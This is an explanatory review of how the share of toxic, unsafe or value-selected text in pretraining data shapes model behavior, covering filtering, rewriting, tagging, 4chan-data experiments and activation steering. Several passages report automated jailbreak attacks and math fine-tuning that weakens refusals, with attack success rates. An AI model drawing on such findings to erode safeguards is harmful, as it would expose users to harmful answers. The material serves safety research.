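# How a model's behavior changes with the share of training data selected for its values

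## Value scores, doses and responses

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from text that its developers choose. Most of this text comes from the web, so it includes threats, slurs and stories about murderous machines. Developers can score each document for the values it expresses, for its harmfulness or for how it depicts AI, and then change how much of a given kind goes into training. Value-selected data are the documents that developers remove, add, repeat, rewrite or mark based on these scores. The amount of this data is the dose, roughly as in pharmacology, and the finished model's behavior is the response.

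How much filtering helps depends on the relation between dose and response. A filter that catches nine-tenths of the unwanted text removes nine-tenths of its effect if behavior changes in proportion to the dose, but very little of it if a trace of such text has nearly the full effect. Few experiments have varied a literal score for values. Most varied something close to one: toxicity, a safety rating, a list of keywords, or the number of synthetic documents (texts a language model wrote to carry a chosen message).

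### The stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. Midtraining keeps the same objective for a shorter run on selected documents, such as long texts or exam questions. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training rewards the good ones.

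*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of answers.

Papers name and divide the stages of training differently. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls the same stage annealing, and *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts annealing as the last part of pretraining.

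### How a document gets a score

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) using a written rubric. Mild profanity gets a 1, non-graphic sexual content or stereotypes about social groups get a 3, and hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal acts get a 5. Each document's score is the highest level that anything in it reaches. In the rubric's example, a sentence in favor of overthrowing a corrupt government gets a 4.

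Rating every document this way costs too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labeling all of FineWeb-Edu, a large open collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million. Developers therefore have a large model label a sample, then train a small classifier to imitate its labels. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model rated 320,000 documents for a Hindi corpus on toxicity and educational usefulness, and small classifiers then took over the rating. Maini and colleagues ran both a small classifier and a mid-sized language model over their data and kept the higher of the two scores, which lets fewer unsafe pages through but causes more false alarms. Keyword lists are even cheaper. To keep hazardous biology out of a corpus, O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document with at least two terms from a list, and in one version of their pipeline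 they sent only the flagged documents to a classifier.

A harm score covers only part of what "values" means. For example, a courteous essay praising blind obedience would probably get a 0 on a safety rubric. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measures values more directly, rating a text from −10 (strongly opposes) to +10 (strongly supports) on one named value at a time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) outlines a way to build a corpus from such ratings. The method places each document in a space of psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic human values, keeps documents within a set distance of a target profile, and thins out those that reinforce the unwanted orientation. Several scores per document may also work better than one. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) object that a single number mixes separate qualities, and built small models that annotate 18 properties, including safety.

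The scores contain a good deal of error, which makes the dose inaccurate too. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied the safety classifier from Maini's group to a very large web corpus. It gave 77.4% of distinct documents a score of 0 and 4.7% a score of 3 or more, which they treated as harmful. They had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-rate samples of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents with a score of 5, it confirmed 2.7% and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code. Of the documents with a score of 3, it rated 85% below 3. An experiment that removes "the harmful 4.7%" of such a corpus therefore removes mostly harmless text, and the true dose is much smaller than the nominal one. The audit covered only flagged documents, so the amount of harmful text the classifier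 missed is unknown.

A document's style can also affect its score. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which rewording documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

### Acting on the score

The simplest intervention is to remove documents. Upsampling raises the share of a kind of document by repeating it or adding more of it; Tice and colleagues did this with synthetic documents about AI systems. Rewriting presents the same information differently. Maini and colleagues turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is a painful part of history. They also tried tagging, which keeps the document but adds a marker of its score. Their marker was a special token scattered through unsafe passages.

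Removing documents shrinks the corpus, so a developer must also decide whether and how to replace them. The loss can be large. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a reproduction of one standard set of web-cleaning rules left 13% of the data. A developer may accept a smaller corpus and either train for less time or repeat the remaining text more often. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the kept text until the total again reached 550 billion tokens. For one model, they also filled gaps in the midtraining data with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. Minder and colleagues left the harmful documents in the training stream but switched off learning on their tokens, which kept the order of the data identical across models.

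Depending on which of these choices a study makes, it compares the unwanted text with no text, repeated ordinary text, or harmless text on a related subject. Studies that add text also differ in their comparisons. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion synthetic tokens to 500 billion others, whereas Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, kept the total fixed by removing web text. The difference is slight at a dose of 1%, but at 100% no web text remains, and its absence may itself change the model.

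### Share, count and exposure

Let N be the number of items (tokens, documents or images) in a training corpus and U the count of selected items. The selected share is p = U/N. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on corpora with different proportions of unsafe pictures. In *No Safe Dose*, they point out that because U = Np, count and share change together unless an experiment deliberately separates them.

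Exposure is the total number of times training processes selected items, counting repeats. If training processes T items in total, drawn evenly from the corpus, each item comes up T/N times on average. Exposure is then U × T/N, which equals pT.

If a corpus of 1 million documents contains 10,000 selected ones and the training budget is 4 million documents, the share is 1%, each document is seen four times, and exposure is 40,000. Replacing 10,000 ordinary documents with selected ones doubles the share, count and exposure. Because exposure equals pT, it always rises with share at a fixed budget, whatever the corpus size. Share can change without count if the corpus size changes. For example, the original 10,000 selected documents would make up 2% of a corpus of 500,000. To change exposure without changing share, an experimenter has to train for longer or shorter on the same mixture.

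A percentage alone doesn't show how much text is involved. One percent of a 500-billion-token corpus is 5 billion tokens, while 420,000 tokens, about what a few hundred web pages hold, is 0.00016% of a 260-billion-token corpus. The first amount is about 12,000 times the second in tokens but only about 6,200 times as large as a share, because it comes from a larger corpus.

A share also depends on its denominator. Half a billion tokens make up 1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage but 0.09% of the 550 billion tokens in pretraining and midtraining together. Counting documents instead of tokens changes the share too. In the work of Minder and colleagues, harmful documents made up 4.7% of distinct documents and 5.5% of training tokens.

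### Four shapes of curve

Suppose an experimenter trains five models on corpora whose share of unwanted text ranges from 0 to 8%, then tests how often each model shows some unwanted behavior. The rates below, in percent, are invented.

| Curve | Share 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| Saturating | 10 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 12 | 27 | 30 |
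| U-shaped | 20 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 24 |

On the straight line, every percentage point of unwanted text adds 2 points of unwanted behavior. On the saturating curve, the first 1% adds more than the next 7%, so a filter that halves the share from 8% to 4% reduces unwanted behavior by 2 points, while removing the last 1% reduces it by 10. The threshold curve barely moves until the share passes 2%, so cleaning below that level has little effect. On the U-shaped curve, unwanted behavior is lowest at a middle share, which could happen if a model needs to see some unwanted text to learn to avoid producing it. The rate at a share of zero is the floor, which no filter can lower. It is 10% in the first three rows.

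It takes several doses to tell these shapes apart. If a behavior's rate is 10% at a share of 0 and 20% at a share of 1%, the relation could be a steep straight line or a curve that is about to flatten. Plotting shares of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100% at equal intervals can also mislead readers, because it makes a straight-line relation bend sharply upward.

Researchers often summarize saturating and threshold curves with the Hill function, which the physiologist A. V. Hill introduced in 1910 for the binding of oxygen to hemoglobin:

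q(p) = q0 + A·p^h/(K^h + p^h)

Here q(p) is the response at share p, and q0 is the floor. A is the most that the selected data can add, so the curve levels off at q0 + A; for documents that reduce unwanted behavior, A is negative. K is the share that produces half of A. The exponent h sets the steepness. With h = 1, the curve climbs fastest at the start, and the share has to grow 81-fold for the effect to go from a tenth of A to nine-tenths. With h = 6, the share only has to slightly more than double, so the curve looks like a threshold. The saturating row in the table has q0 = 10, A = 20, K = 1% and h = 1; the threshold row differs only in K = 3% and h = 6.

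When h = 1 and p is far below K, the formula reduces to q0 + (A/K)·p, a straight line. An experiment limited to very small doses can therefore find a proportional effect that would level off at larger doses. The Hill function either only rises or only falls, so it does not fit a U shape. Because it has four adjustable parameters, a close fit to five or six points is weak evidence that the formula is right. Friedrich and colleagues, who fitted it to rates of unsafe images, use it only as a descriptive summary.

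### Kinds of response

Measuring a model's values takes as much care as measuring the share of selected training data. An experimenter may ask the model what it believes, for instance whether most people who use AI mean well. Multiple-choice tests describe a situation and offer set answers. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and report a model's misalignment rate, which is how often it picks the misaligned action. They asked every question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, because wording and order alone can change a model's choice. In free-text tests, the model writes its own answer and a judge, usually another language model, grades it. Action tests give the model a task, such as dividing money in a game or using software tools.

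Some multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write an answer. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has a free-text mode with judges and a lettered mode that compares the probabilities a model assigns to "A" and "B". Minder and colleagues also use probabilities, because a model that has to write an answer may refuse to choose.

Training can change one of these measures without changing another. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of one model on synthetic documents that described AI users as either helpful or exploitative. In a trust game, the model could send part of $10 to another player, who received triple the amount and could return some of it. The copies trained on the "helpful" documents sent about $8.60 to an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, while those trained on the "exploitative" documents sent $3.70. But when asked how much the other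 player would return if sent the full $10, both groups predicted about $15.

Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections on values into about a tenth of the training documents. Models that got the reflections only in midtraining resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model) at least as well as models that had them from the start, but their choices in moral dilemmas did not improve.

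A model's statements about its own conduct are an especially poor substitute for measuring that conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their measured behavior on nine tests. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it rose only to 0.24 when the models could read the exact test questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the relation was negative for several traits, with higher self-ratings accompanying behavior that showed the trait less.

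The scale of a test can also affect the shape of the curve. Agreement with a statement cannot go above 100%, so the curve for stated belief may flatten at a dose where the same model's actions are still changing.

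## Toxic web text: removing it by score and adding it in steps

Developers have long filtered web text for insults, threats and obscenity, mostly without publishing how the filtering affected the model. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one property of the corpus at a time. The models are small by today's standards, and the toxicity results come from base models rather than assistants.

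### Cutting a corpus at five scores

Their main corpus was C4, a cleaned snapshot of the web from 2019. They scored its documents with the Perspective API, an automatic rater that returns a number from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and removed every document above a cutoff. They trained a new model for each cutoff (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3). Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 185 billion tokens, so a stricter filter reduced the amount of unique text but did not shorten training.

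To test for toxic output, Longpre and colleagues used prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half so that a model could continue the first half. They drew 25 continuations per prompt and counted the prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They also used prompts that mention a gender, race or religion, and report the share of individual responses to these that were toxic. To test detection, they trained each model further on labeled examples of offensive and hateful text, then measured how well it distinguished such text from other text.

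| Score cutoff | C4 removed | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic responses to identity prompts | Change in detection | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 3.9% | – | – |
| 0.95 | 2.3% | 41.9% | 84.3% | 3.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 5.1% | 40.3% | 81.1% | 3.1% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 14.2% | 34.8% | 71.3% | 2.4% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
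| 0.5 | 24.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 39.2% | 19.8% | 55.0% | 1.2% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Removing the 2.3% of C4 with the highest Perspective toxicity scores had no visible effect. After that, toxic output on non-toxic prompts fell by about half to two-thirds of a percentage point for each further percent of the corpus removed. This nearly constant rate is odd because the removed text gets milder as the cutoff drops. Perspective's scores are meant as probabilities, so a document with a score of 0.4 is more likely harmless than toxic. Yet removing the documents scored between 0.3 and 0.5 reduced toxic output as much, per percent of the corpus, as removing those scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

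Part of the reason may be that Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the text to remove and to grade the output, so the filter removed the kind of text that the grader penalizes. Human readers might notice a smaller improvement. Chance may also play a part, since the researchers could do only one run per cutoff. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points on the same detection test, so the losses in detection at the four milder cutoffs could be noise. The loss at 0.3 is harder to dismiss. It comes mostly from DynaHate, a collection of hateful text written to fool classifiers, where the score on the hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

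The same cutoffs reduced toxicity less on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that include books, code and research papers. A cutoff of 0.5 removed 19% of the Pile and reduced toxicity by 27%, averaged over the three measures of toxic output. A cutoff of 0.3 removed 40% and reduced toxicity by 31%. On C4, toxicity at the strictest cutoff was down 52% and still falling. The reduction can therefore level off on one corpus and not on another, even with the same rater and model.

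The smaller corpus alone does not explain the fall in toxic output. Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 with a quality classifier, which keeps text that resembles Wikipedia and books. Those filters removed between 9 and 54% of the corpus, and toxic output rose by 7 to 11%. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a more direct control, on a much smaller model. Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39% of its training corpus. Removing all of them clearly reduced the model's preference for stereotyped sentences. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences hurt general language skill equally but did not reduce bias as much. The study measured social bias rather than toxic output, but it supports the view that the content of the removed text matters.

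Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the least toxic 7.8% of C4. This raised the share of everything else by only about a twelfth, but toxic output rose by 16%. The resulting model detected toxic text better than any of the toxicity-filtered models. It also improved by 1.7% on question answering, while the stricter toxicity filters made question answering worse. The researchers concluded that developers who want a model to recognize toxic text should keep more of it in the training data and curb toxic output later by other means.

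None of the filters brought the toxicity rate near zero. Even after filtering removed 39% of C4, one non-toxic prompt in five still led to at least one toxic continuation. Later training can also change this rate. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, on about 150,000 more web documents, roughly a fiftieth of the number in its original corpus. The share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% when those documents were non-toxic, and rose to 77% when they were toxic.

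### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Gehman and colleagues also measured how much toxic text web corpora contain. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training corpus and 2.1% of those in OpenWebText, an open imitation of it. If 2% of a corpus is toxic and a filter catches 80% of the toxic text, the filter removes 1.6% of the corpus and leaves toxic text equal to 0.4% of it. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, that leaves 2 billion toxic tokens.

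Filters also remove harmless text by mistake. Let p be the toxic share before filtering, r the fraction of toxic text that the filter catches, and f the fraction of harmless text that it wrongly removes. The toxic share afterward is

p′ = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr − (1 − p)f)

With p = 2%, r = 80% and no false positives, p′ is 0.41%, slightly above 0.4% because the corpus is now smaller. If the filter also removes 5% of the harmless text, p′ is 0.43%. The toxic share hardly changes, but the filter now discards 6.5% of the corpus, and three-quarters of what it discards is harmless.

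On the invented straight line from the previous section, cutting the toxic share from 2% to 0.4% lowers the rate of unwanted behavior from 14% to 10.8%, which leaves one-fifth of the effect above the floor. On the saturating curve, the same cut lowers the rate from about 23% to about 16%, which leaves more than two-fifths of the effect.

The errors are also systematic. According to Gehman and colleagues, toxicity detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. The detectors overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority ("I'm a gay man") and of text in African American English, and they can miss hostility in polite language. In a made-up example, 1% of a corpus mentions some group harmlessly and 0.1% is politely hostile to it. A filter that wrongly removes 30% of the harmless mentions and catches 20% of the hostile ones leaves 0.7% and 0.08% of the original corpus. Both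 amounts fall, but the hostile share of the text about that group rises from 9.1% to 10.3%.

Longpre and colleagues found similar side effects on subject matter. In the Pile, books contained far more profanity and sexual content than average but also scored high on quality, so a toxicity filter reduces the amount of fiction. A cruder filter, a list of banned words, removed 21% of C4 and reduced toxic output by 26%, about the same reduction as the 0.7 cutoff achieved by removing 14%. Longpre and colleagues also cite an earlier audit of C4 that found little English from American minority communities remained after filtering.

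At a cutoff of 0.5, Perspective flagged 2.1% of OpenWebText but 24% of the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used. The corpora differ, and the teams may have scored long documents differently, but with a tenfold gap, the "toxic share" in one experiment can't be applied to another. Perspective's agreement with people is also limited. When three members of Gehman's team rated 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective in 88% of comparisons. Agreement was 80% for text written by GPT-2, which is what is scored in the toxicity tests.

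### Filters that remove knowledge

Filters can also target the information a text contains rather than its tone. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, removed documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a larger pool of documents to keep the filtered corpus the same size as the unfiltered one. Accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing: (33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 0.33. Performance on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

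The other two-thirds of the advantage remained. Hazardous text may have slipped past the classifier, or ordinary chemistry and biology may be enough to answer many of the questions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and a better classifier would help only in the first case.

Better scores on a classifier test did not guarantee a better filter. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on synthetic documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model that they had trained on labeled examples reached 0.94. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions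 than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The result above came from using the small model alone.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deliberately varied labeling errors. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about a 30th of the computation.

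To simulate worse labels, they flipped a random fraction of the classifier's decisions. If the classifier is right with probability a, flipping each decision with probability r gives an error rate of 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a). Their classifier agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time, so flipping one decision in 20 raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even a small increase made the filter much less effective when the error rate was low, but further increases made little difference once it was high. A saturating dose-response curve would produce this pattern, because the model would learn most of its medical knowledge from the first medical text that got through the filter.

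A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the cutoff, so the filter removes nearly all the unwanted text along with a good deal of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works better as models grow, since a larger model can learn a harmless subject from the text that remains. Lowering the cutoff also makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. They expect their findings to extend to filtering text about misaligned AI but did not test this.

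They also asked whether a model without medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. In the toxicity experiments, by contrast, cleaner training text made models worse at recognizing toxic text. Rathi and Radford suggest that the two tasks differ. A model without medical text only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Most words in toxic documents also occur in harmless text, so filtering out those documents does not make the words unfamiliar, and the model has to learn how their use differs.

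### Adding 4chan to clean text

If a model needs examples of toxic text to recognize it, training on some might also make toxic output easier to suppress later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of C4 plus increasing amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts come from its "politically incorrect" board, which *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks.

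The team raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points and trained two models at each share, using different random seeds. Every model got the same amount of clean text from C4, so models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The extra 5.6 billion tokens equal 28% of the clean text and 22% of the total, so "25%" is approximate. To check that the extra text did not distort the comparison of general ability, the team compared models at equal token counts. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 31.2% without 4chan, peaked at 32.8% with a 20% share, and fell to 31.4% at 25%.

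Without further treatment, more 4chan data made the models more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and 3,000 from Toxigen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, many about minorities. They used Perspective to score the continuations for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100. At a 4chan share of 10%, the Toxigen score was 49.5, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 alone.

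They then tried to reduce the toxicity, either by instructing the model to be respectful or by steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it generates text. The model has 384 attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. For each head, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate toxic from non-toxic text using the head's activations, the numbers it computes. Each probe gives the direction in which that head's activations shift when the text is toxic. To steer the model, they took the 30 heads whose probes separated the texts best and pushed their activations in the opposite direction at every generation step, using three different strengths.

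Pushing harder also damages the model's ordinary language. The last two columns of the table show the loss on web text, which measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
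| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

In every row except the first, the model with 4chan in its training text is less toxic. It also did better than models trained on documents with toxicity tags written into them. After steering, toxicity on Toxigen fell as the 4chan share rose to about 10%, then increased but stayed below the clean model's level. This U-shaped curve appeared at all three steering strengths.

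Part of the 10% model's advantage comes from comparing the two models at equal steering strength, which damages them unequally. Strong steering raised the loss of the 10% model to 3.23, but that of the clean model only to 2.88. It is fairer to compare them at similar loss, as with medium steering of the 10% model (2.85) and strong steering of the clean one (2.88). The 10% model then does far better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on *RealToxicityPrompts* (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, where the losses are also close, it does better on both tests. The benefit is therefore clear for light steering, but for heavier steering it appears on only one test. Li and colleagues describe probes trained on Toxigen texts. If the same probes set the steering directions, that may explain why the gain is so much larger on Toxigen.

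Steering is uncommon in commercial assistants, so the team also tried two common post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers and direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. The datasets were general-purpose.

| 4chan share | SFT, Toxigen | SFT, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
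| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

The effect is large after DPO. DPO barely helped the clean model, whose Toxigen score fell from 41.4 to 38.9, but it took the 10% model from 49.5 to 27.5. Toxicity is lowest at 10 or 15%, depending on the test. After SFT the curve has the same shape but spans less than 2 points on Toxigen, too little to trust with two seeds per dose. SFT still removed the added toxicity, taking the 10% model from 8 points above the clean one to 2 points below it.

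Li and colleagues also attacked four of the models with a program that searches for prompts that draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about equally often on the clean model (80%) and the 10% model (82%). With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

### Why toxic text might help

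Li and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of a network's activations. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some overlap. The team defines the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

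Here v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it points the same way as another one or exactly opposite. For example, three directions spread evenly over a plane are 120 degrees apart, and each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are 30 degrees apart instead, their entanglement is 0.87.

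This matters for steering because pushing a model along one direction also moves it along any direction that overlaps with it. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for some harmless concept, each unit of push against toxicity also moves the model 0.8 units away from the harmless concept. The hypothesis is that concepts that are rare in the training data get poorly separated directions, and more examples make those directions clearer.

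They first tested this on a toy network unrelated to toxicity. Its training data were sequences from three simple random processes, each with four distinct patterns, for a total of 12 concepts. The network had only four dimensions to represent them. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be smaller than √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which is about 0.43 here. The team made one of the three processes rare and gradually raised its share of the data, training ten networks on each mixture. As the share grew, the entanglement of the rare patterns fell sharply and approached the average of the others, about 0.8, which is still far above the theoretical minimum of 0.43.

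The team could not measure entanglement directly in OLMo-1B, because no one knows how many concepts a real language model holds, so they compared linear probes instead. On average, attention heads in the model with 25% 4chan data separated toxic from non-toxic text better than heads in the clean model, by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering uses only the best heads. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the 4chan model and 6 in the clean one. This difference is small and depends on what one counts as toxic.

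The account explains the initial fall in steered toxicity better than the later rise. Steering worked best at 10% 4chan, but the evidence for a clearer direction comes from the model with 25%, and detection kept improving as the share of 4chan grew. If clearer concepts were the only factor, steered toxicity should have kept falling. One possibility is that adding more 4chan also makes the model more likely to write toxic text, while each addition improves separation less, so that past some point the first effect outweighs the second. Li and colleagues say that too much toxic data can reduce steerability, but they leave the cause and the exact relationship open.

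The best share of toxic data may well differ for other models and corpora. The paper calls 10% the best point for its small model and corpus, and advises developers to find their own by experiment. It tested only one model size and one extreme source, and used Perspective to score all the output. Posts from one forum share slang, topics and format, so the models may partly have learned to recognize 4chan posts, which would be easier to steer away from than the toxicity scattered across ordinary web pages.

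The zero point is uncertain too. Li and colleagues treat C4 as clean, but its standard cleaning relies on a list of banned words. When Longpre and colleagues applied such a list to C4, the resulting model still gave toxic continuations to 32% of non-toxic prompts. The smallest share of toxic data that Li and colleagues added was 5%, more than the 2 to 4% of toxic documents that Gehman and colleagues found in the web text collected for GPT-2 and in an imitation of that dataset. A developer deciding whether to filter such a corpus is choosing among shares between 0 and 5%, and the experiment tested nothing between those two points.

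## Rewriting and tagging documents by safety score

Filtering out a harmful document also removes anything useful in it, and the 4chan experiment suggests that a model may need some toxic text to learn what to avoid. Rewriting and tagging avoid this loss. Researchers have tried both using safety or toxicity scores, and in a few cases they varied how much text they rewrote or tagged.

### From score to training text

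Maini and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text, and used each web page's safety score to decide what to do with it:

- Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context about the harm.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request. A language model then turned these conversations into "moral education" articles.

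The share of text in each band depends on the corpus and the scorer. In the web corpus that Minder and colleagues scored with this group's classifier, about 77% of documents scored 0, 18% scored 1 or 2, and 5% scored 3 or more. The split in Maini's corpus probably differs. Educational pages are likely to contain less harmful text, but keeping the higher of two scores moves some pages into higher bands. False alarms do less damage here than in filtering, because a harmless page that scores 2 is rewritten instead of removed.

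The team rewrote the pages with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. For each page, they picked a random prompt from a set covering formats such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter and a talk between two friends, mostly for middle school students. The prompts instructed the model to keep the main ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. Earlier prompts for a summary or a rewording with a disclaimer often produced text that left out key facts. The final pipeline produced more than 100 billion tokens.

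The prompt for the worst pages is to write a conversation in which one speaker makes a harmful request based on the page and the other declines, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The articles then restate the moral lesson in the style of an educational website, without the dialogue.

### Adding the steps one at a time

To see what each step contributes, Maini and colleagues pretrained a series of models, adding one kind of data at a time. They post-trained the models on data that included examples of refusals, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. This kind of fine-tuning is called "benign" because it is unrelated to safety, but it often weakens a model's refusals. They then measured the attack success rate, which is how often a model complied with harmful requests.

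| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning | Average on nine general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text, all scores | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages (scores 1–3) | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals (scores 4–5) | 25.1% | – |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + tags on unsafe passages | about 8% | – |

Before the math training, the models had similar attack success rates, which the team describes as near zero. The standard model's rate then nearly quadrupled, which implies that it started at around 10%. A test that stopped after post-training would have missed most of the difference between the models.

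Training on only the safest text made the model comply with harmful requests more often than training on all the text did. The two models did about equally well on general benchmarks, so a loss of general ability doesn't explain the result. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Longpre and colleagues found that stricter toxicity filters steadily reduced toxic output, but they measured abusive language in a base model's continuations, not compliance with harmful requests. The two results are compatible because a model may write fewer insults and still explain how to commit fraud when asked.

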